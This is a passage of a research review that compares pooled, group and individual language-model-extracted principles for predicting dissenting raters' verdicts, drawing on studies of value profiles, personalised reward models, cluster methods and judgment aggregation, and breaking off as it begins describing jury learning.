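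Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets and put most weight on the four with more than 30,000 ratings. The table shows accuracy on held-out ratings, with profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last column gives the profile's usable information as a share of the information in the examples.

| Dataset | Nothing | Demographics | Profile | Examples | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinion survey) | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
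| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
| DICES (toxicity in chatbot conversations) | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgments) | 59.2% | none recorded | 77.3% | 77.9% | 94% |

Examples of the rater's own ratings were the most informative, followed by profiles and then demographics. On the opinion survey, however, all the demographic facts together were slightly more informative than a profile, and political ideology alone raised accuracy to 59.2%. Demographics added almost nothing on hate speech and toxicity, although Fleisig and colleagues had found much larger gains from similar facts about raters of offensive comments. One possible reason for the difference is that the decoder here was tested only on new raters, so it could not identify anyone from an unusual combination of facts.

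Profiles preserved over 70% of the usable information in the examples on all four large datasets. This figure may be slightly generous because the encoder could use every rating set aside for it, while the decoder received at most 32 examples, or 16 for DICES. On the three datasets with human raters, a profile was only about as useful as four to eight of the rater's own ratings.

So if the only aim is to predict Joan's next verdict, it is probably better to give the executor her past verdicts than principles drawn from them. The advantage of principles is that she can read them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could correct their own profiles, and compare this to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her judgments and principles until they fit together. Such corrections might matter a good deal, because several sets of values can explain the same ratings,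 and the encoder may output any one of them arbitrarily.

The quality of a profile also depends on the model that writes it. On the toxicity data, profiles from two smaller models made predictions less accurate than they were with no information about the rater. Profiles from the larger of the two lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 69.9%. A test of individual principles could therefore fail because the model wrote a poor profile, even if the rater's principles would predict her verdicts well.

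Some evidence also suggests that the decoder's predictions reflected the meaning of the profiles. The researchers took pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions for the same item and asked Gemini to match each profile with its prediction. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. In an example about choosing not to get a vaccine, the decoder gave "moral" a 92% probability with a profile emphasizing individual liberty, and "immoral" a 94% probability with one prioritizing the collective good.

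### Do the gains reach dissenters?

The decoder that was given no information about the rater had still been trained on thousands of ratings by other people, so it is a pooled predictor. On the three datasets with human raters, profiles outperformed it by 3.9 to 8.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that a written description of one person can improve on pooled knowledge, but weaker evidence about pooled *principles*, because the decoder learned from ratings rather than a written list of principles.

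None of these results is reported separately for dissenters and the majority. The 4.3-point gain on hate speech could mean that every rater gained 4.3 points, or that a fifth of them gained about 21 points and the rest nothing. The arithmetic of shrinkage suggests that unusual raters should gain more, but Sorensen and colleagues leave the question of who is poorly represented to future work. They suggest measuring how poorly each rater fits her best profile, and note that a poor fit might mean either that the system cannot express her values or that she answered at random. As with Joan and Ruth, repeated judgments would be needed to tell these two cases apart.

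The 18-point gain on ValuePrism can't be evidence about how well profiles predict people's moral verdicts, because the dataset's "raters" are written values, rights and duties rather than people. ValuePrism looks like the most relevant of the datasets because its ratings are judgments of whether an act is moral, but the researchers treated each of about 4,500 values, rights and duties as a separate annotator. One "rater" might be a duty to protect public health, and its ratings would be what that duty implies about various acts.

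It also helps to explain why profiles did so well there. Applying a single duty doesn't require weighing it against others, whereas Joan has to balance honesty against privacy, loyalty and whatever else a case involves. The ratings there also came from a short text, so a short text can easily sum them up.

ValuePrism is still useful for checking the extractor, since the principle behind each "rater" is known. The decoder was 80.1% accurate when given the original value, right or duty, and 77.3% accurate when given the profile that the encoder had inferred from the ratings. The inferred profile contained about 80% as much usable information as the original. So a language model can recover most of a principle from its applications when a single principle lies behind them, but this result doesn't show whether a person's verdicts have such a source.

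### Two users with three principles each

Findeis and colleagues came closer to testing individual principles in the strict sense when they generated constitutions for two individual users, one from 9 choices and the other from 12. They changed the prompts for these constitutions so that the principles would be more specific to the user and the executor would follow them more closely instead of relying on its own preferences.

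They had no held-out choices to test the constitutions on, and accepted this because they wanted to explain existing choices, not predict new ones. They also warned that a constitution would transfer better between more similar users. The choices were chat preferences, so even a proper test would have been weak evidence about moral verdicts.

A rule can very easily fit nine choices by chance. If a model proposes forty candidate rules, each with an independent 50% chance of agreeing with each choice, there is a 55% chance that at least one will agree with eight or more of the nine, even though none has anything to do with the user. By the earlier formula, nine judgments predict better than the pool only for someone more than a third of *s* from the average, assuming that all nine bear on the same consideration. If there are three principles to find, there are about three choices from which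 to infer each one.

The missing test could have been run, though only crudely. A researcher could have extracted principles from eight of a user's nine choices, used them to predict the ninth, and repeated this for each choice. That would give only nine predictions per user, but a few hundred users would provide enough to compare individual constitutions with a pooled one.

### A simulated dissenter

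The clearest comparison of pooled and individual training for a dissenter comes from Dong and colleagues, whose measure of the room for personalisation appeared earlier. They studied reward models and not written principles. A reward model gives each chatbot answer a score *r*, and its training adjusts the scores so that the answers people preferred come out higher. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

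P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Nobody can read a list of reasons out of such a model, but it raises the same question of whose choices should train it.

They compared eight methods:

- a pre-trained reward model with no further training
- a pooled model, trained on everyone's preferences
- an individual model for each user
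- a single model that reads a user's ID before each prompt
- a shared personalised model, which learns a numerical representation of each user alongside what users have in common
- variational preference learning, which infers hidden features of a user from her choices
- group preference optimisation, which practises on many users so that it can infer a new user's preferences from a few examples
- retrieval, which shows a language model the three most similar of the user's past comparisons.

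Only one of the three datasets came from people. In it, five annotators judged summaries of Reddit posts and matched the majority choice 81–87% of the time. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences for expertise, informativeness and style, and they matched the majority only 51–59% of the time. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users, and they matched the majority between 33% and 93% of the time.

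User 8, at 33%, is the only user below 50%. The table compares this user's results with the average for the other seven.

| Method | Other seven users | User 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 65% | 40% |
| Pooled model | 77% | 35% |
| Model with user IDs | 79% | 36% |
| Variational preference learning | 77% | 35% |
| Retrieval | 47% | 60% |
| Shared personalised model | 88% | 57% |
| Individual model | 82% | 71% |
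| Group preference optimisation | 71% | 81% |

The pooled model was 42 percentage points less accurate for user 8 than for the other users. The individual model recovered 36 of those points, or about 85%. The shared personalised model recovered only about half, although it was the best method for the other seven users. It learned from all users at once, which seems to have pulled its predictions for user 8 towards the majority, as one would expect from shrinkage. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would still choose it, because it averages 84% across all eight users, compared with 81% for the individual models.

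User 8 is an unusually easy dissenter to predict, however. The pooled model was wrong about 65% of this user's choices, so reversing all its predictions would have been right about 65% of the time. That is only six points below the individual model and better than the shared personalised model. As with the flipped labels earlier, this would not work for Joan, who usually sides with the majority. User 8 is also perfectly consistent, so a model could in principle reach 100% accuracy. The individual model closed just over half of the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and 100%.

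How much individual models helped depended strongly on how much the people in a dataset disagreed. On P-SOUPS, where the six users have conflicting preferences, the pooled model was no better than guessing, at 49–50% accuracy with any amount of data. Individual models scored 74% with 1,000 training comparisons and 80% with 50,000. On the human summary data, where the annotators mostly agreed, individual models scored 56% with 1,000 comparisons and 62% with 35,000, while the pooled model scored 59% and 64%. As the trade-off predicts, when people are close to the average, splitting up the data lowers accuracy more than modeling each person raises it, even with thousands of examples.

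### New users with thirty comparisons

Researchers are unlikely to collect thousands of moral verdicts from each rater, so it matters more how well a method works with a small number. Dong and colleagues tested this on Personal-LLM with new users who supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons.

| Method | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Pooled model, trained further on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
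| Model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Group preference optimisation | 83% | 85% | 85% |

With only 30 comparisons, group preference optimisation came within two percentage points of an individual model trained on the full dataset, which scored 85%. Training the pooled model further on the new user's choices made it slightly worse, and using a similar user's model barely helped.

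These results suggest that the pool can help predict a dissenter's verdicts in a way that the simple trade-off leaves out. The formula takes only the average weight from the pool, but other people's judgments also show how people tend to differ. If a system has learned that some raters are strict about secrets in general, a couple of Joan's verdicts may be enough to identify her as one of them. An extractor could do something similar by reading many raters' principles before writing hers.

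The method's accuracy varied widely between users, though. It was the most accurate for user 8, at 81%, but scored 46% and 49% for two other users, which is worse than guessing. Simulated users also probably differ in fewer ways than people do, so thirty of Joan's verdicts might not predict her others as accurately.

Retrieval, the method most like giving an executor a few of Joan's past verdicts, did little better than guessing on any dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the small language model they used, LLaMA-2-7B from 2023. In the value profile study, examples of a rater's past ratings were the most informative input, but the researchers had trained the decoder to use them.

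### Does personalisation make models less safe?

Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalisation tax", a decline of up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning after training on individual preferences. They started with a reward model that did well on RewardBench, a standard set of such tests, and tested it again after this training. Their detailed results don't support attributing the decline to personalisation.

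| Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 92% | 84% |
| Individual models, Personal-LLM | 88% | 83% |
| Pooled model, Personal-LLM | 83% | 75% |
| Individual models, P-SOUPS | 82% | 77% |
| Pooled model, P-SOUPS | 70% | 58% |

Individual models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, while the pooled model lost up to 22 on safety and 26 on reasoning. On the human summary data, the individual models lost nothing on either test. The damage seems to come from training a model on style preferences that have little to do with safety, and pooling contradictory preferences made it worse. Written principles need not cause this damage, because the executor can read a list without retraining, but a list could still contain a dangerous principle.

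### Users whose preferences few others share

A personalised model can still serve people with unusual preferences badly. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) call this personalisation unfairness in *PAFO*, and trace it to how many other people share a user's preferences. They define a user's support rate as the average share of other users who would make the same choices. Users with low support contribute little to the total training error, so a shared model can fit them poorly with little effect on its overall score.

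The tests used only simulated users. One dataset had 100 users built from the Personal-LLM material, with 20 training comparisons each. The 15% with the lowest support rates formed the minority. The other dataset, DSP, had 500 users who each preferred one of five styles of answer. Three of the styles, each preferred by 5% of the users, counted as minorities.

| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
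|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group preference optimisation | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Learned user representations | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| The same, with more weight on minority users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On Personal-LLM, two of the personalised methods predicted minority users less accurately than the pooled model did. Group preference optimisation, which had been the best method for Dong and colleagues' user 8, predicted these minority users correctly only 34% of the time. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different language models and amounts of data per user. They do show that a method won't necessarily help dissenters just because it is personalised or helped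 a dissenter in another experiment.

PAFO stands for Pareto fairness optimisation. A Pareto improvement makes at least one group better off and none worse off. The method tries to achieve one in three steps:

1. It trains a personalised model on everyone's data, which tends to favour the majority.
2. It trains copies of this model further, each on the data of one minority group, to produce a specialist for that group.
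3. It trains a single final model to match the specialists. For each comparison, the target is how strongly the specialist for that user's group prefers one answer to the other.

The last step also keeps the users' actual choices as a target, with the total error being

α × (error on actual choices) + (1 − α) × (difference from the specialist).

Training requires group labels, but the final model can make predictions for a new user without one. Compared with the pooled model, it recovered about 59% of the minority's fall in accuracy on Personal-LLM and 91% on DSP. Most of this recovery came from the learned user representations, and PAFO improved on them by about five points for minority users. PAFO did not reduce the majority's accuracy on Personal-LLM and reduced it by less than a tenth of a point on DSP.

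A comparison within the study is more relevant to individual principles. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist from the second step was right about minority users 86.7% of the time, nearly 12 points more than the final model, but right about the majority only 74.5% of the time. On DSP, it scored 82.7% for minorities and 49.4% for the majority. Its lower accuracy on the majority rules it out as a single model for everyone. But written principles can differ from person to person, since an executor can use Joan's list to predict Joan's verdicts and Maria's list to predict Maria's. The specialist's errors about the majority would then not matter, so it would be the better choice.

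These minorities were probably easier to learn than real dissenters. Zhao and colleagues created the Personal-LLM users with settings that make nearly every user follow one of ten scoring models, so 100 users amount to about ten points of view. Each unusual user therefore probably has several near-copies that a specialist can also learn from, while Joan may have none in a real pool.

### The comparison that nobody has published

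No published study appears to have tested whether pooled or individual written principles better predict the held-out moral verdicts of human dissenters. The value profiles describe individuals in writing and were tested on held-out data, but the only moral dataset has no human raters, and the results do not separate out dissenters. The single-user constitutions are written principles for real people, but they were not tested on held-out data. The reward model studies report results for dissenters, but those dissenters are simulated, their preferences are not moral verdicts, and the models contain no principles.

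Among studies of people, the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a person's own principles predict her verdicts better than pooled ones. But its models were neural networks, and it grouped people by stability instead of dissent.

A study could fill this gap without much difficulty by recruiting a few hundred people to judge the same hundred dilemmas independently, with some repeated, and extracting principles from growing numbers of each person's verdicts. If the trade-off is right, individual lists should overtake the pooled list early for consistent dissenters like Joan, and late or never for Maria. If the two lists did equally well for Joan even after eighty verdicts, then probably either her dissent does not follow principles that a model can put into words, or the executor is not applying them. Giving the executor her raw verdicts instead of the list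 would help distinguish these explanations. If it then predicted her other verdicts much better, her dissent would be regular, and the problem would be how the principles were worded or how the executor applied them.

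## Do principles for demographic groups or clusters of raters serve dissenters?

One compromise between using only Joan's few verdicts and using the whole pool's is to extract principles from people who resemble her. If forty people each judge ten dilemmas about secrets, they provide 400 verdicts, far more than Joan alone is likely to give. If they share her outlook, combining their verdicts won't erase it.

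How much this helps depends on how alike the members of the group are. In the earlier example, raters' weights on secrecy had variance *t*² across the pool, so using the pool's average for everyone gave an average squared error of *t*². Suppose that differences between groups account for a share *g* of this variance. If each group is large enough to measure its average well, using that average for its members gives

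average squared error = (1 − *g*)*t*².

With *t* = 0.2*s*, a typical rater's own data become more accurate than the pool's average after 25 relevant judgments. They become more accurate than the group's average after 50 judgments if *g* is one half, and after about 26 if *g* is 5%. In the 5% case, the group's average is hardly more accurate than the pool's.

### Dissent within the group

Suppose Joan belongs to a group of 40 in a pool of 200, and everyone judges the millionaire as follows.

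| | Blame the writer | Do not blame the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Joan's group | 24 | 16 |
| Everyone else | 16 | 144 |
| Whole pool | 40 | 160 |

Pooled principles that return the majority verdict predict 160 people's verdicts correctly. If Joan's group has its own principles, and they return the group's majority verdict, the predictions are right for Joan and the 23 members who agree with her. But they are wrong for the other 16 members, whose verdicts the pooled principles predicted correctly, so correct predictions rise only from 160 to 168. The predictions are still wrong for the 16 people outside the group who also blame the writer.

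Group principles therefore create new dissenters, who agree with the pool but not with their own group. If the same 16 people disagree with their group on case after case, the group's principles will predict their verdicts worse than the pooled principles did.

Separate principles also change a verdict only if the group's majority opposes the pool's. If only 16 of the 40 members blamed the writer, the group would still be much more critical than the rest of the pool but would have the same majority verdict. Demographic groups probably share the pool's majority verdict in many cases, because the differences between them are often small, as with race in the sentiment labels that Prabhakaran and colleagues studied.

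A study of group principles should therefore report accuracy separately for members who usually agree with their group and those who usually don't. The main studies of group principles and clusters have not done this.

### Fitting rules to a group's labels

Oesterling and colleagues developed Annotator Policy Models, which are short lists of rules that approximate how a person or group labels texts. They applied them to part of DICES, in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. These are safety ratings, not moral verdicts. The method has four steps:

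1. A language model helps to build a list of concepts that might affect safety ratings. For DICES, the list includes things that the user or the chatbot does, such as asking a follow-up question.
2. Another language model records which concepts are present in each conversation. The concepts are meant to be factual, so the model records that a conversation mentions a weapon, but not whether the mention is harmful.
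3. An algorithm searches for combinations of concepts that predict the "unsafe" labels. Each rule is a combination such as "the user makes a false claim AND the chatbot changes the subject". A conversation counts as unsafe if at least one rule applies, and as safe otherwise.
4. To compare two people or groups, the researchers list the rules that appear in one model but not in the other.

The executor here is mechanical, so no language model can use its own moral leanings to settle conflicts between rules. A language model still has some influence through how it codes concepts.

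The researchers tested the rules on held-out texts only against labels from language models and labels supplied with two other safety datasets. The rules matched the language models' labels 71–83% of the time. In another test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. Comparing the rules correctly revealed this difference, which is encouraging, but two people are unlikely to differ so clearly.

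Oesterling and colleagues modeled demographic groups in DICES by taking a majority vote within each group and then fitting rules to the resulting labels. When a group splits 24 to 16, the algorithm never receives the views of the 16.

The rules did reveal some plausible differences between groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The millennials' model had a rule for this case that combined three concepts: a false claim presented as true, a kind chatbot and a change of subject. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education labelled this unsafe, and those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

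A group's rules don't necessarily describe its values. When the researchers modelled people individually, they found that some had labelled conversations unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. If this misunderstanding is more common in one group, that group's rules may reflect it. The researchers warn against using their group findings to predict an individual's decisions.

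### How much of a disagreement do the rules explain?

To check whether a group's unique rules reflect real disagreements, Oesterling and colleagues defined a measure called the unique rule contribution. For groups A and B, it looks only at conversations that A labelled unsafe and B labelled safe:

unique rule contribution = conversations where a rule unique to A applies and no shared rule does ÷ all conversations that A labelled unsafe and B labelled safe.

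Suppose there are 20 such conversations. Rules unique to A apply to 12 of them, but a shared rule also applies to three of those 12. The three don't count, because the shared rule would have predicted "unsafe" for both groups. The contribution is therefore 9/20, or 45%.

The researchers conclude that unique rules consistently predict unique behaviour. However, they do not describe splitting the 350 conversations into training and test sets, and the formula covers the whole dataset. The measure therefore seems to show how well the rules fit disagreements that helped to produce them. A rule that requires three or four concepts at once may apply to only a few conversations, so it could easily fit by chance.

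The measure also ignores false alarms. In the example, if A's unique rules also applied to another 40 conversations that both groups consider safe, the contribution would still be 45%. The fitting procedure discourages false alarms on the conversations it uses, but the measure doesn't show how common they would be on new ones.

Two groups can also have different rules without disagreeing much. The contribution was low for some comparisons involving White raters, and Oesterling and colleagues found that the unique rules in such cases were often alternative ways to identify conversations both groups considered unsafe. A difference between two lists of principles is therefore weak evidence of different values until someone checks it against the labels.

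When a weighted version of the models was fitted to 1,000 random samples, each containing 80% of the training data, most of the weights changed little. Some weights for racial groups varied more because there was less data for each group. The fitted weights are therefore fairly stable, but this check didn't test how well they predict new ratings.

Finally, they compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the majority vote of all 123 raters. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The rules explained less of the disagreement for women, White raters, Generation Z and people with a college degree. These were the largest groups in their categories, so their labels probably had more influence on the overall majority.

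### Adding a minority's rules to the majority's

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the unique rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's list, so that it covers conversations any demographic group considers harmful. This may be sensible for a safety policy if missing a harmful answer is much worse than blocking a harmless one, but it is a poor way to predict people's verdicts. In the example of 200 raters, adding a rule from Joan's group to the pooled list would change the predicted verdict on the millionaire to "at fault" for everyone, so the list would be right about 40 people instead of 160.

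Adding rules also cannot change a verdict from unsafe to safe, because every rule in these models is a reason to call a text unsafe. Suppose most people condemn hiding money from a partner, while a minority thinks adults may keep their finances private. A text whose writer hides money is already unsafe under the majority's rule, and no rule the minority adds can change that verdict. Representing the minority would require deleting the majority's rule or adding an exception to it.

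This limitation matters more for moral verdicts than for safety ratings. The researchers assume that people call a text unsafe because of something in it, and that nothing in a text makes it safer. But people often excuse conduct they would otherwise condemn. Someone may blame a person for hiding money unless that person's partner was violent, in which case the violence is a reason for the verdict "acceptable". The models could express this only indirectly, for example by adding "the partner was not violent" as a separate concept that the rule requires.

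### Constitutions for two regional groups

Findeis and colleagues used the PRISM dataset to extract constitutions from the chat preferences of people born in two different regions, Group A and Group B. Earlier research had found that Group A ranked the language model Mistral-7b unusually high and that Group B ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. To find out why, they selected 30 comparisons in which members of Group A preferred Mistral-7b to another model and 80 in which members of Group B rejected Llama-2-7b.

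| Whose choices | Own group's constitution | No constitution | Other group's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 77.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Group B | 61.5% | 57.1% | 37.9% |

Each constitution fitted its own group's choices best. Compared with using no constitution, it matched about six more choices out of 30 for Group A and three or four more out of 80 for Group B. Neither result was measured on held-out choices.

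Group A's constitutions strongly favoured concise answers, while Group B's often favoured more detailed ones. Reversing every prediction that Group A's constitution made about Group B's choices would have given the right answer about 62% of the time, slightly more often than Group B's own constitution did. This suggests that the constitutions differed mainly on one question, probably how long an answer should be.

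It is hard to attribute these preferences to the groups because of how the comparisons were selected. Mistral-7b won every comparison in Group A's set, so the constitution might just describe how Mistral-7b's answers differed from those of other models. Extracting principles from people elsewhere who also preferred Mistral-7b would test this. If the principles were the same, they would explain why people preferred the model, but we would learn little about the region.

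The selection also removed disagreement within each group. If some members of Group A preferred a longer answer to Mistral-7b's, those choices were not in the data, so the high score doesn't show that the constitution suits Group A in general. Findeis and colleagues urge particular caution in explaining demographic preferences, because several explanations may fit the data and someone could choose one that supports a prejudice.

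### Grouping raters by their judgments

A researcher can also ignore demographics and group people who judge alike. Sorensen and colleagues did this with value profiles, which are written descriptions of raters' values. They picked 100 profiles at random and had the decoder predict ratings with each one. They then searched for a small set of profiles that gave the lowest total error when they matched each rater with her best-fitting profile. Each profile in the set describes one cluster. A new rater joins the cluster whose profile best predicts the ratings she has already given.

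On two datasets, eight clusters were enough to do about as well as individual profiles. Two clusters kept less of the usable information in raters' own examples. On toxicity ratings from DICES, they kept 60%, compared with 71% for individual profiles. On OpinionQA, a US opinion survey, they kept 51%, compared with 74%.

Clusters kept much less information on the other two large datasets, hate speech and ValuePrism. Sorensen and colleagues report that clusters kept 20% or more on these datasets, while individual profiles kept 76% and 94%, respectively. ValuePrism's thousands of "raters" are not people, so the ValuePrism result doesn't show whether people's moral verdicts would fit into a few clusters.

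The clusters also predicted ratings better than demographic groups did. Two clusters did better than country on DICES, and four did better than religiosity on hate speech and than political ideology on OpinionQA. The comparison somewhat favours the clusters, because assigning someone to a cluster requires some of her ratings, while her country or religion can be known without any.

Whether clusters match demographic groups depends on the subject. On OpinionQA, one cluster consisted mostly of liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives, although the method had no access to anyone's politics. On DICES, people in every demographic category were spread almost evenly across four clusters. This counts against using demographic rules for that kind of data. If the main disagreement is between people of the same age, sex and education, a majority vote within each demographic group will hide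 most of it. The two studies used different parts of DICES, but their tasks were similar.

The DICES clusters may not help someone like Joan either. With two clusters, the profiles mostly described how sensitive people were to toxicity in general. One included a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other a strong reaction to negativity. Those profiles would identify Nora, who is stricter than most people about everything, but not Joan, who is strict only about secrets. Using four clusters added some nuance, such as the view that context and intent matter.

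The search for clusters also favours large groups because it minimises *total* error. Suppose there is room for one more profile. One candidate would reduce error by 1 unit for each of 300 people, and another by 10 units for each of 20 people. The search picks the first because it reduces total error by 300 units rather than 200. A small group with distinctive values may therefore have no cluster of its own, even if a separate profile would help each member much more.

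### Small clusters and dissenting clusters

The smallest clusters might be where dissenters are found, and *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem reassuring on this point. Its model reads three of a user's past choices between chatbot answers, writes a description of the user's preferences and a weighted list of criteria, and uses the list to score new answers. It therefore resembles a system of individual principles, but for chat preferences. The paper sorts the descriptions into 50 clusters, which it calls user prototypes.

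On PRISM, the prototypes contained between 18 and 930 choices each, with a median of 105. The model predicted 65.3% of all choices correctly, and its average accuracy was 65.2% when every prototype had equal weight. It was therefore about as accurate for small prototypes as for large ones. A pooled reward model scored 63.4% overall but only 60.6% with equal weights, which suggests that it did worse on the small prototypes.

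Accuracy still ranged from 58% to 75% across prototypes, but this spread could be largely due to chance. An accuracy of 65% has a standard error of nearly 5 points for a prototype with 105 choices, and about 11 points for one with 18. The standard deviation across prototypes was only 4 points, smaller than either of these errors. The small prototypes also had too few choices to show whether the model did badly on any particular one.

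A prototype's size measures how many descriptions resemble each other, not how often the people in it disagree with others about the same answers, so a small prototype is not necessarily a dissenting one. The descriptions also depend on the request: one user wanted specific suggestions when asking for music, but openness to several viewpoints when asking about moral responsibility. The same person can therefore belong to different prototypes, and a small prototype may just reflect an unusual topic on which nearly everyone would choose the same answer.

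Dissenters can also be in large clusters. Joan and Maria might have very similar descriptions because both care about honesty, trust and fairness in relationships, yet they disagree about the millionaire. The support rate that Zhao and colleagues used is better for finding people like Joan, because it measures how many others would make the same choices.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well similar users' preferences can substitute for the user's own. The table shows accuracy on PRISM when the model averaged several scores, some based on the user's own preferences and some on those of similar users from the same prototype.

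| Scores from the user's own preferences | Scores from similar users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65.3% |
| 0 | 8 | 57.7% |
| 16 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 64.6% |
| 32 | 0 | 67.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, so using eight similar users improved on guessing only about half as much as using a single score based on the user's own preferences. Adding eight similar users to sixteen of the user's own scores raised accuracy slightly, but adding sixteen similar users lowered accuracy. This fits the earlier shrinkage arithmetic. The best weight on other cluster members is probably even lower for someone who disagrees with her own cluster.

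## How can many raters' judgments be combined without silencing dissenters?

Individual and group principles allow a different prediction for each person, but some systems have to give everyone the same answer. A forum either removes a comment or leaves it up, and a chatbot's developers have to decide how it will respond when someone asks about the millionaire. Someone then has to combine the raters' judgments, and the stage at which they combine them partly determines what happens to dissent.

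### Three points at which to merge

Suppose ten raters, including Joan and Maria, have each judged a hundred dilemmas, and a system must now judge a new one.

The designers can merge the labels by majority vote on each dilemma before extracting any principles. This takes the least work and produces a single list that anyone can read, but the vote discards Joan's dissenting verdicts along with those given by mistake.

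They can instead extract a separate list of principles from each rater's verdicts and then merge the lists, for example by letting the raters vote on which principles to keep. The raters then at least vote on Joan's rule about hiding money, and she can defend it. But the merged list doesn't show how each rater balances her principles. Joan and Maria may both care about honesty and privacy but rank them differently, so if the list contains both principles, the executor has to choose a ranking.

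Designers can also keep the lists separate, have the executor apply each one to the new dilemma, and merge only the ten predicted verdicts. This preserves the most information. The designers can see who probably dissents, and they can change the voting rule later without extracting the lists again. But no single list explains the result, and every rater has to supply enough verdicts for her own list. Prediction errors can also make dissent look rarer than it is. If two of the ten raters dissent, and the executor predicts their verdicts correctly 60% of the time and the other eight every time, the predicted vote will contain an average of 1.2 dissenting verdicts.

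### When merged reasons contradict merged verdicts

Merging reasons and merging verdicts can produce opposite answers, even if every rater is consistent. Suppose three raters all believe that an act is wrong only if the person broke a promise and had no excuse.

| Rater | Did the person break a promise? | Did the person lack an excuse? | Was the act wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
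| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three raters think the person broke a promise, and two think there was no excuse. If a system merges these answers and then applies the principle, it judges the act wrong. If it merges the raters' verdicts instead, it judges the act not wrong. As in Anscombe's paradox, separate majorities produce a conclusion that most of the raters reject. The raters already agree on the principle, so giving them all the same constitution would not remove the conflict.

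*Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) traces this problem, the discursive dilemma, to law, where a defendant can be liable if the judges vote on each legal issue but not liable if they vote on the outcome. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager wrote that they did not clearly understand how a court should proceed in such cases. The philosopher Philip Pettit recognised that the problem was more general and gave it its present name.

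No voting rule can completely solve the problem of combining raters' judgments. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no method can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgments on connected questions if it accepts any consistent judgments the raters might hold, counts all raters equally, and settles every question in the same way from the answers to that question alone. Designers usually give up the last condition. They either have raters vote only on the reasons and derive the verdict from the results, or have them vote only on the verdict and leave the reasons unsettled.

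Ordinary patterns of votes can produce this conflict. Suppose that each rater in a large pool accepts each of the two conditions with probability *p*, independently. A majority accepts each condition whenever *p* is above 50%, but the share of raters who accept both is only *p*², which stays below 50% until *p* reaches about 71%. At *p* = 60%, merging the reasons leads to the verdict that an act is wrong, though only 36% of the raters think so. With three conditions, the conflict persists until *p* reaches about 79%, so principles with several qualifications, like those produced by Clifford and colleagues' refined procedure, are more prone to it.

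Merging the verdicts is better for predicting as many raters' verdicts as possible, because "not wrong" matches two of the three raters' verdicts and "wrong" matches only one. Merging the reasons instead lets the system justify its answer by a principle everyone accepts. In a discursive dilemma, merging the reasons also gives the minority's verdict, but this does little for dissenters in general because it depends on how the votes on the reasons fall.

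### Weighting raters by reliability

Keeping every rater's verdict until the end doesn't help Joan if hers gets little weight in the final vote. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* illustrates this risk by merging moral scores that language models gave to 42,501 summarised dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. Its algorithm alternates between estimating the consensus and estimating how reliably each model's scores track it, and gives the more reliable models more influence.

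This works well against noise. When the researchers added a simulated rater who scored every dilemma 0 or 1 at random, the plain average agreed with that rater more than with any real model, while the weighted consensus hardly changed.

But the same weighting reduces Joan's influence. In the simplest version of such a method for yes-or-no verdicts, a rater who matches the consensus with probability *a* receives

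weight = log(*a* / (1 − *a*)).

Maria, at 95%, gets a weight of 2.94, and Joan, at 60%, gets 0.41, so Maria's verdict counts about seven times as much. Ruth, the careless rater, gets the same weight as Joan. A rater who agrees with the consensus less than half the time gets a negative weight, so her verdict of "wrong" counts as evidence that the act was acceptable.

The study distinguishes plausible alternative views from poor performance, but it identifies poor performance by low agreement with the consensus, which can't separate the two. The researchers then adjusted the model that agreed least, Llama-2-13B, to bring it closer to the others. On judgments based on duty-based ethics, its F1 score against the consensus rose from 38 to 59. This may be harmless when the raters are language models, but the same adjustment would make a model of Joan less accurate. For people, it would be better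 to weight raters by how consistently they answer repeated questions, which would reduce Ruth's influence without reducing Joan's.

### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a way of merging predicted verdicts in which someone chooses explicitly whose verdicts count. They tested it on toxicity ratings and not moral verdicts. Their data contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280 on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The method has five steps:

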